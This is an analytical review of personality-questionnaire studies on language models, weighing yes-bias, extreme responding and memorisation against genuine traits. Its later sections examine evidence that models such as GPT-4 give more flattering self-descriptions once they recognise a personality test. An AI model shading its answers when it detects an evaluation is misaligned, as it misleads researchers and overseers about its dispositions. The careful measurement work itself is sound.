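The study reports that the models' trait scores cluster near the midpoint, but this does not rule out a strong shared lean. The answer scale forces heavily biased models' scores toward the middle, and the five constant models score 3 by definition. The least biased models' scores are therefore better evidence of whether the models share a lean.

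### Individual reactions to single words

Two months before the 56-model study, Kriegmair and Wulff reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that models have an individuality that response bias can't explain. Their word-rating study collected 74.9 million ratings on 14 qualities. Wulff is an author of both papers.

Each model's stable reactions to particular words accounted for an average of 16.9% of the variance. The share was 4.8% for how positive or negative a word is, where the models largely agreed, but 22.6% for how exciting it is and 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it seems. In simulated data without any such reactions, the same analysis attributed less than 0.033% of the variance to them.

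Both results can be true, mainly because a questionnaire score is an average over many items. Averaging partly cancels out a model's reactions to single items but doesn't reduce its bias. Suppose that model-specific reactions have a variance of 17 per item and directional bias a variance of 10. On one item, the reactions account for more of the variance between models. In the average of 30 items, their variance shrinks to 0.57 while that of the bias stays at 10, so bias accounts for 95% of the variance between models.

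The percentages are also shares of different totals. Kriegmair and Wulff divide by all the variance in the ratings, including differences between words on which all the models agree. They call that agreement "trait", which is confusing because the other study uses "trait" for what distinguishes one respondent from another. The bias share excludes both the agreement and the noise.

A model could therefore have a recognisable character without scoring higher or lower than others on any broad trait. It might judge words about violence more leniently than other models do and words about dishonesty more harshly, and still score average on morality overall.

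A response style could be mistaken for individuality in this analysis because the bias term covers only a constant shift. If a model stretches all its ratings away from the average by a factor s, its rating of each word differs from other models' ratings by (s − 1) times the shared rating of that word. This difference varies from word to word, so the analysis counts it as a model-specific reaction.

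A second test suggests that models differ in more than how far they stretch their ratings. The researchers predicted each model's reactions on one quality from reactions on the other 13, either its own or another model's. Predictions from the model's own reactions explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as predictions from another model's. If models differed only in stretching, their reactions would be proportional to one another and the two predictions would do equally well. It is unclear how much of the 16.9% comes from stretching and whether the reactions affect what models do outside a rating task.

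### The claim that personality scores are reliable and valid

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case that personality tests work on some models. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, followed in 2025. The team tested 18 models, the newest being GPT-4o, on the 300-item IPIP inventory, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 11 scales of related qualities such as mood, aggression and creativity.

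Each model answered under 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short biographies (one begins "I like to garden. I like photography.") with five phrasings of the instruction and five of the answer scale. The researchers treated the 1,250 answer sheets from one model as if they came from 1,250 people. Their statistics therefore describe how a single model's answers vary when it plays different characters, whereas the 56-model study compares models in their default state.

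For Flan-PaLM 540B, the best performer, alpha was between 0.95 and 0.98 on the five IPIP scales. Differences in yes-bias can't explain this, because each scale has 60 items and between 40% and 60% of them are reverse-keyed. If the answer sheets differed only in yes-bias, the highest possible alpha would be 0.59, for a scale with 36 items keyed one way and 24 the other. An alpha of 0.95 requires an average correlation between items about ten times as high as yes-bias alone could produce.

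PaLM 62B, a base model, looks very different:

| Scale | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Agreeableness | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.55 | 1.00 |
| Neuroticism | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Openness | −0.35 | 1.00 |

Omega measures how well a single factor accounts for the answers. Serapio-García and colleagues judge this model's responses markedly unreliable. Yes-bias would produce this combination. If all the raw answers rise and fall together, one factor describes them perfectly, but reverse-scoring makes about half of them run opposite to the rest. Alpha then depends on small differences in the number of reverse-keyed items. With a correlation of 0.9 between raw answers, a 36–24 split between the two keying directions gives an alpha of 0.57, and a 33–27 split gives −0.57. Only the 0.67 for agreeableness is too high for yes-bias alone.

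The base versions of Llama 2 failed for another reason. In the 7B model, alpha was at most 0.05 and omega at most 0.26, so its answers had almost nothing in common, not even a consistent response bias. Reporting both statistics is a simple way to tell a biased respondent from a random one.

Yes-bias can't explain most of the remaining evidence for the stronger models either. The last column below covers another possible explanation, that some prompts call for a more admirable character than others.

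| Finding | Could yes-bias produce it? | Could differences in desirability? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the two personality questionnaires correlate at 0.90 on average (Flan-PaLM 540B, GPT-4o) | Hardly, because it nearly cancels out of the IPIP scores | Yes |
| More agreeable answer sheets report less aggression | No | Yes |
| More extraverted sheets report more good moods and fewer bad ones | No, it would raise reports of both | Yes |
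| Told to be extremely low or high in extraversion, Flan-PaLM 540B has median scores of 1.07 and 4.98 | No | Partly |
| Questionnaire scores correlate at 0.67 on average with ratings of the models' social media posts | No | Partly |

Scores of 1.07 and 4.98 on a balanced scale are possible only if yes-bias is very small. At 4.98, it can be at most 0.02. Under such explicit instructions, the model clearly answered according to the items' content.

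Desirability is the more serious alternative explanation. Serapio-García and colleagues checked 13 correlations between personality scores and related qualities, and all 13 have the sign expected if the scores reflect a single good-to-bad dimension. A character at the good end would be sociable, kind, diligent, calm, creative, cheerful and slow to anger. In the larger models, scores on supposedly different traits also correlated substantially, with average absolute correlations of 0.39 to 0.55. But when the researchers prompted one model for different levels of a single trait, its scores on the other traits stayed relatively stable, which counts against a single dimension.

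The social media result is the study's best evidence that questionnaires predict more than other questionnaires. Four models wrote status updates, and software for judging personality from text rated the updates. However, the prompts for both tasks contained the same trait adjectives. A model told that it is "extremely talkative" will agree that it is talkative and also write talkative posts. The correlation between the ratings and the questionnaire scores shows that the models followed the description in both tasks, but not whether their scores without an assigned personality predict anything.

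The two studies' results are therefore mostly compatible. If no answers reached the ends of the scale, a yes-bias that was the same under all 1,250 prompts would leave alpha unchanged, but the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would still give different profiles. The evidence supports the claim that some models can play a described personality consistently, but it gives little support to the idea that a model's default score measures a personality of its own.

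Getting the same results on repeated tests doesn't show that they reflect a trait either. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave models the same instruments repeatedly, in several languages, and found stable profiles specific to each model. Directional biases are also stable, at least within one inventory. A model that answers 4 to everything has a stable profile, and on an unbalanced questionnaire that profile will differ from those of other models. To show that a profile reflects the trait, the researchers would have to find it in the forward-keyed and the reverse-keyed items separately.

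## Re-reading the evidence that models flatter themselves

The best-known experiment on self-flattery in language models is reported in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland et al., 2024). The researchers gave eight models a 100-item IPIP questionnaire on the Big Five traits and varied the number of items per prompt. The more items a prompt contained, the more desirable the answers became. The researchers attribute this to socially desirable responding and argue that yes-bias can't fully explain it. They are probably right about yes-bias, but another result in the same study is stronger evidence for this than the test they cite.

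### One question at a time or twenty

The researchers ran 30 trials per model, giving it between 1 and 20 items per prompt and asking for one number from 1 to 5 for each item. They started a new chat for each prompt, so the model couldn't see its answers to other batches. When the batch size rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's scores for extraversion, conscientiousness, openness and agreeableness rose by about 0.75 points, or 1.22 standard deviations of human scores. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02, a drop of 1.10 standard deviations. A rise of 1.2 standard deviations would take an average person to about the 88th percentile.

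To compare models, the researchers averaged the size of the change across the five traits when going from 1 to 10 items per prompt:

| Model | Average change in points | In human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B chat | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
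| Llama 3 70B | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |

Within each family, the larger or newer model changed more. All the models are now several generations old. The methods section dates every run to August–December 2023, but the Claude 3 model identifiers are dated February 2024, so at least those runs must have happened later.

The researchers also tested whether the models could recognise a personality survey. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified it more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. Salecha and colleagues think that recognition and the size of the change go together, but the two are only loosely related. GPT-3.5 recognised the survey less often than PaLM 2 but changed more, and Claude 3 Haiku changed less than either.

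Telling the model what it is reading is a better test of recognition. When told that the items came from a Big Five survey, GPT-4 gave more desirable answers even with one item per prompt, so the change doesn't require a long prompt. The change was about as large as when GPT-4 received five unlabelled items. In Stanford HAI's interview *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, describes this as the models "catching on".

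Another possible explanation is that the model keeps its answers consistent with its earlier ones, so two slightly flattering answers in a batch may lead to more. The published conversations could be used to test this. The model receives the whole batch before it writes its first number, so if recognition is responsible, the first answer in a batch of 20 should be as desirable as the last. Consistency would instead make the answers more desirable further down the list. The researchers also ran the questionnaire with the items in random order, so differences between early and late items should average out.

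### The reversed versions

To test for yes-bias, Salecha and colleagues wrote two more versions of the questionnaire, one with only forward-keyed items and one with only reverse-keyed items. GPT-4's scores changed by an average of 0.81 points on the standard version, 0.76 on the all-forward version and 0.37 on the all-reverse version. The researchers reason that if yes-bias were the whole explanation, reversing the items would have eliminated the effect.

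That reasoning depends on the direction of the remaining change. With the standard version, four traits rose by about 0.75 and neuroticism fell by 0.85, so the average of the signed changes would be 0.43. The published 0.81 must have been calculated either by ignoring direction or by counting a fall in neuroticism as positive. If direction was ignored, a growing yes-bias would produce changes of the same size with both reworded versions, because all five scores would rise with the all-forward version and fall with the all-reverse one. The remaining change of 0.37 is evidence against yes-bias only if it was still toward the desirable end.

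The standard version is more informative. Salecha and colleagues don't say how many of its items are reversed, but their comparison with all-forward and all-reverse versions implies that it has both kinds. IPIP scoring keys generally list both, and the key for its 50-item sample questionnaire starts with five of each. A growing yes-bias doesn't change the score on a balanced scale, and if only a quarter of the items were reversed, it would have to grow by 1.5 points to raise the score by 0.75.

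Neuroticism provides a second test. A growing yes-bias could lower neuroticism by 0.85 while raising the other four scores only if the neuroticism items were mostly reverse-keyed and the items on the other scales mostly forward-keyed. A desirability bias would lower neuroticism regardless of the mix of items.

The equation for raw answers predicts what would happen if yes-bias and self-flattery were both at work. The table shows the average change toward the desirable end, counting a fall in neuroticism as positive and assuming that half of the standard items are reversed. On the all-forward version, yes-bias moves four traits toward the desirable end and neuroticism away from it, so only three fifths of the bias remains in the average.

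| Explanation | All-forward | Standard | All-reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-bias grows by 0.8 | +0.48 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Desirability grows by 0.8 | +0.80 | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| Desirability grows by 0.57 and yes-bias by 0.32 | +0.76 | +0.57 | +0.38 |
| Size of the published change | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.37 |

The third explanation fits the two reworded versions but not the standard one. If yes-bias only adds a constant to each answer, a mixed version's result must lie between those of the all-forward and all-reverse versions, whatever the proportions. The published result for the standard version is above both. It is only slightly above the all-forward result, and Salecha and colleagues report no significant difference between the two, but it is 0.24 points above the prediction for a balanced form.

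In the interview, Salecha says that reverse coding made higher scores "worse rather than better", which may mean that the all-reverse version described anxiety instead of calm. Yes-bias would then count in full instead of at three fifths, but the standard version would still have to fall in between.

The wording is the more likely cause. The all-reverse version used negations, whereas IPIP's own reversed items mostly use opposites. In a related set of IPIP scales, for example, only one of the 15 reverse-keyed items for agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability contains the word "not". The standard version probably contained many reversed items too, and it showed no loss, so reversal by itself doesn't seem to weaken the change.

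A rough calculation shows how often GPT-4 would have to misread negations to produce this result. Suppose half of the all-reverse items came from the standard version and still changed by 0.81. The newly negated half must then have hardly changed (−0.07) to bring the average down to 0.37. This would happen if GPT-4 misread about half of the negations, because each misread item moves the score the wrong way. If the researchers instead rewrote every item with a negation, misreading 27% of them would bring the average down to 0.37.

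The second figure is more plausible for GPT-4, which got at least 60% of the negated questions right in Shu and colleagues' tests. There are also possible explanations other than misreading. The reworded items may be less clearly admirable or shameful, or GPT-4 may already have answered them more favourably when asked them one at a time, leaving less room to improve. PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* gives "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot" as examples of the two codings. Someone who chats happily at parties without being the centre of attention would reject both.

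Rewording the items was also unnecessary to answer the question. A researcher can already calculate a trait score and a bias score at each batch size from the standard version. If the trait scores move toward the desirable ends while the bias score stays the same, yes-bias did not contribute to the shift.

### More flattering or just more emphatic?

The reversed versions and the fall in neuroticism don't rule out a change in how far GPT-4's answers lie from the midpoint. Suppose it has the same slight bias toward desirable answers in every condition. Given one item, it mostly answers 3, perhaps because a statement about parties doesn't obviously apply to a program. Given twenty, it treats them as a questionnaire to fill in and uses the whole scale. Agreeableness scores would then rise and neuroticism scores would fall, on both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, without any change in the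 underlying bias.

GPT-4's neuroticism score was 0.13 points from the midpoint of 3 with one item and 0.98 with twenty, a 7.5-fold increase. If the same multiplier explained the other traits, a score that rose by 0.75 would have started at about 3.12 and ended at 3.87. This would be a serious rival explanation if the other traits all started close to 3. Scores that started much higher, say at 3.5, would count against it, because multiplying their distance from the midpoint by 7.5 would take them off the scale.

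Telling GPT-4 that it was answering a Big Five survey doesn't separate the two explanations, since the label may also make the model more willing to take a side. Counting the midpoint answers at each batch size would help. Adding neutral statements would also help, because larger batches would move the answers to those statements away from the midpoint only if the model had become more emphatic in general.

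Even if this rival explanation were correct, GPT-4's answers would still lean in a desirable direction. But we would have to revise the claim that recognising a test makes the model present itself better than it otherwise would.

### Testing newer models

The closest later test is *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026). In April 2025, O'Malley gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 four health questionnaires, 100 times with each item in a separate request and 100 times with all items together. The prompts asked the models to imagine being a random member of the public. Scores moved significantly toward the desirable end in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire.

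The ranges below cover the four models' averages. Higher scores are worse on the first three questionnaires and better on the last.

| Questionnaire | Items alone | All items together | Published average for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 (anxiety, up to 21) | 13.0–15.8 | 7.6–10.1 | 2.7 for men, 3.2 for women |
| PHQ-9 (depression, up to 27) | 13.5–17.5 | 5.6–11.2 | 2.7 for men, 3.1 for women |
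| AUDIT (alcohol use) | 2.5–13.1 | 2.7–10.3 | 3.8 |
| FANTASTIC (healthy lifestyle, up to 100) | 59.6–64.4 | 70.8–75.2 | 73.9 |

Both exceptions were on the alcohol questionnaire. GPT-4o's shift was not statistically significant after correction for 16 comparisons, and GPT-4o mini's answers indicated more drinking, not less, when it was given all the items.

O'Malley didn't use reversed items, but the four questionnaires provide a rough substitute. A growing preference for low numbers would have lowered all four scores, but the lifestyle scores rose in every model while the anxiety and depression scores fell. The comparison is loose because the questionnaires use different answer labels.

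The table also suggests another interpretation, that showing all the items together makes the models' answers more typical. It moved the model's average closer to the human one in 15 of the 16 combinations, including the one where GPT-4o mini reported more drinking, though that case is close to a tie (1.37 points away before and 1.32 after). The models were supposed to imagine a random member of the public, so moving toward the human average makes their answers more accurate. A single question about feeling nervous may lead a model to answer as an anxious character, while the full list of symptoms may lead it to answer based on how many of them an ordinary person would have. O'Malley warns that the published averages come from particular populations, and he didn't test the difference statistically. Still, his results fit this interpretation about as well as the one that models flatter themselves.

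He also points out that his two conditions differ in prompt length, in the mixture of pleasant and unpleasant content, and in how recognisable the questionnaire is. With items alone, the anxiety and depression answers averaged at or slightly above the middle of the scale, so a habit of choosing the middle might explain some of those scores. It can't explain the alcohol results, where all four models averaged between 2.5 and 13.1 points out of 40, well below the middle.

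*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* provides ordinary scores for GPT-5 but doesn't compare batch sizes. It lists these averages from 20 runs of the Big Five Inventory. The last column divides the difference between GPT-5's and people's scores by the human standard deviation.

| Trait | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People | GPT-5's difference |
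|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 | +1.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 | +1.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 | −0.1 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 | +0.8 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 | −1.1 |

Here the models score well beyond the human average on four traits, so the "more typical" explanation doesn't work. But a general tendency to pick flattering answers doesn't predict this profile either. Psychologists usually count high extraversion as desirable too, and GPT-5 is no more extraverted than people are. Perhaps "talkative" is a weaker compliment for an assistant than "reliable", or perhaps the model answers 3 to items about social life because they don't fit it.

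Recent models can flatter themselves when told to. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) told nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families to make a good impression. On rating scales, all nine shifted toward the desirable end on all five traits. To reduce this shift, the paper proposes making models choose between equally desirable statements. The models were playing assigned characters and following an instruction, so the result doesn't show what they do unprompted.

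*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to simulate respondents to an American election survey. On most items, the simulated answers were more concentrated on the desirable option than real respondents' answers were. But simulated respondents often vary too little regardless of the question, as in the Lithuanian audits, so desirability may not explain all of the concentration.

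*How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* reports that GPT-4o's simulated respondents scored high on a "Lie" scale, which psychologists use to detect socially desirable answers, and concludes that they try to match social expectations. But a sample of real people cited in the paper scored even higher, so the high scores may be a fair imitation of how people fill in that scale.

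Evidence from indirect questions is more relevant to self-presentation. Ye and colleagues describe research in which models avoided claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but expressed them when asked indirectly. If the direct questions were all keyed in the same direction, a yes-bias would have raised hedonism scores along with the others. However, direct and indirect prompts differ in many ways, and the indirect answer isn't necessarily more accurate.

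### How this fits with the 56-model study

Meyer and colleagues' finding that directional bias accounts for most of the differences between 56 models need not contradict Salecha and colleagues, who measured how one model's scores change as its prompt grows. Meyer and colleagues measured how models differ when each item is given in a fresh chat. GPT-4 showed the least flattery in that condition, with a neuroticism score of 2.87, which is roughly consistent with Meyer and colleagues' observation that trait scores cluster near the midpoint.

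A shared shift in trait scores is also invisible to the correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages. Here are three imaginary models whose agreeableness scores all rise by 0.7 when they see twenty items instead of one:

| Model | One item: forward | One item: reverse | Twenty items: forward | Twenty items: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans toward no | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
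| No lean | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Leans toward yes | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

The trait scores rise from 3.0–3.1 to 3.7–3.8. The correlation between the two averages is still 0.99, so the bias share stays at almost 100%. All three models now describe themselves favourably, but the differences between them still come almost entirely from yes-bias and no-bias.

Real models don't all shift equally. The eight changes Salecha and colleagues measured have a variance of about 0.045. If 56 models had a trait variance of 0.06 and a bias variance of 0.36, the bias share would be 86%. If their flattery also varied by 0.045, independently of trait and bias, the bias share would still be 77%.

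Meyer and colleagues also argue that desirability can't explain the response bias they found, because it would appear in the trait score instead. This is correct when the admirable and shameful items pull equally hard. Let d₁ be the upward pull on the admirable forward-keyed items and d₂ the downward pull on the shameful reverse-keyed ones. The two formulas then give

trait score = θ + (d₁ + d₂) / 2

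bias score = b + (d₁ − d₂) / 2

If flattery raises a model's agreement with flattering items by d₁ = 0.3 and lowers its agreement with unflattering items by d₂ = 0.9, it raises the agreeableness score by 0.6 and lowers the bias score by 0.3. On a neuroticism scale, where the forward-keyed items are the unflattering ones, the same pulls lower the trait score by 0.6 and the bias score by 0.3. The model then appears slightly biased toward disagreeing on both traits, though the only cause is that flattery affects its answers to unflattering items more. This shift in the bias score is half the difference between the pulls, so it is unlikely to account for the large biases of many open-weight models. It could matter for the proprietary models, whose biases are smaller.

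The 56-model study may already contain the data for a larger version of the batch experiment. Meyer and colleagues gave the open-weight models the 300-item personality inventory both in fresh chats and with the preceding items visible. They compared the two conditions on the consistency of the answers, which a shared shift wouldn't affect. Comparing the trait scores instead would show whether seeing earlier items makes these models describe themselves more flatteringly, and the same answers could be used to calculate a bias score for each condition.

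### Do models just know the test?

Big Five questionnaires and their scoring keys have been public for decades, so models may have seen them in training. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values, morals and "dark" traits such as narcissism, but not on the 100-item IPIP form. The table gives the averages over all models and questionnaires.

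| Task | What the prompt supplied | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item word for word | The questionnaire's name and the item's number | Edits needed: nearly twice the item's length |
| Fill in a hidden keyword | The rest of the item | 41% correct |
| Name the trait an item measures | The item and a list of traits | 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect |
| Give the points each answer earns | The item, its trait, the answers and a reminder to reverse-code if needed | Off by 0.33 points |
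| Choose the answer that earns a given score | The same, plus the target score | Off by 0.44 points |

Han and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires have contaminated the models' training data, but only the first two of their five tasks test memory. The models did poorly on the first, partly because some refused to reproduce the text. On the second, GPT-5 filled in 79% of the hidden keywords, which suggests that it has memorized many items. The other three are easy for anyone who understands English. A person who has never seen the Big Five Inventory can work out that "is reserved" concerns extraversion and that agreement should lower the score.

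The results still matter for self-flattery because they show that many models can tell which way an item counts. On the Big Five Inventory, 11 of the 21 models made no mistakes when assigning points to answers. These models could give a flattering answer to a reversed item without yes-bias interfering. The exceptions include Llama 3.1 405B, which was off by 1.30 points on average, compared with 2.4 for scoring an item completely backwards.

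Knowing the scoring key doesn't explain why a model would aim for a high agreeableness score instead of a low one. Memorization can rival desirability as an explanation only if models have also learned which answers to give. Han and colleagues suggest that models may reproduce the profiles described in the scientific literature. If those are average human profiles, GPT-5's scores should be close to the human averages, but on four traits they are about a standard deviation away. A newer model could instead have learned from papers on earlier language models that chatbots score as agreeable and calm. This is harder to exclude, and it would make the published profiles partly self-fulfilling.

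Salecha and colleagues found similar shifts with paraphrased items, so the effect in GPT-4 doesn't depend on the exact wording. But a paraphrase is still recognisable as part of a personality test. A stronger experiment would use new items about traits that no well-known questionnaire measures, and people would rate the desirability of each statement beforehand. If the shift depends on familiarity with published tests, batch size should make no difference to these items. If models favour desirable answers in general, the shift should follow the ratings. Salecha and colleagues suspect that the effect may be weaker for less familiar traits and for traits where neither end is clearly better.

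### Matching patterns to causes

Most of these explanations make different predictions once a questionnaire contains both desirable and undesirable items in each keying direction. Four statements are enough to illustrate this:

- "Sympathize with others' feelings" is forward-keyed for agreeableness and desirable.
- "Insult people" is reverse-keyed for agreeableness and undesirable.
- "I worry about things" is forward-keyed for neuroticism and undesirable.
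- "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed for neuroticism and desirable.

The fifth column is for neutral statements. The numbers are typical raw answers on a five-point scale. A real study would need many items of each kind.

| Sympathize | Insult | Worry | Keep my cool | Neutral items | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes-bias, or a pull toward the number 5 |
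| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No-bias, or a pull toward the number 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Mostly 1 and 5 | Extreme responding added to a desirable lean of unknown strength |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 to 4 | Misresponse: the model follows the topic and overlooks the reversal |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 to 4 | Content: the model describes itself as kind but anxious, which desirability alone can't explain |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 to 4 | Undecided between desirability and a disposition that really is kind and calm |
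| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Undecided between midpoint responding, ignored content and a moderate disposition |
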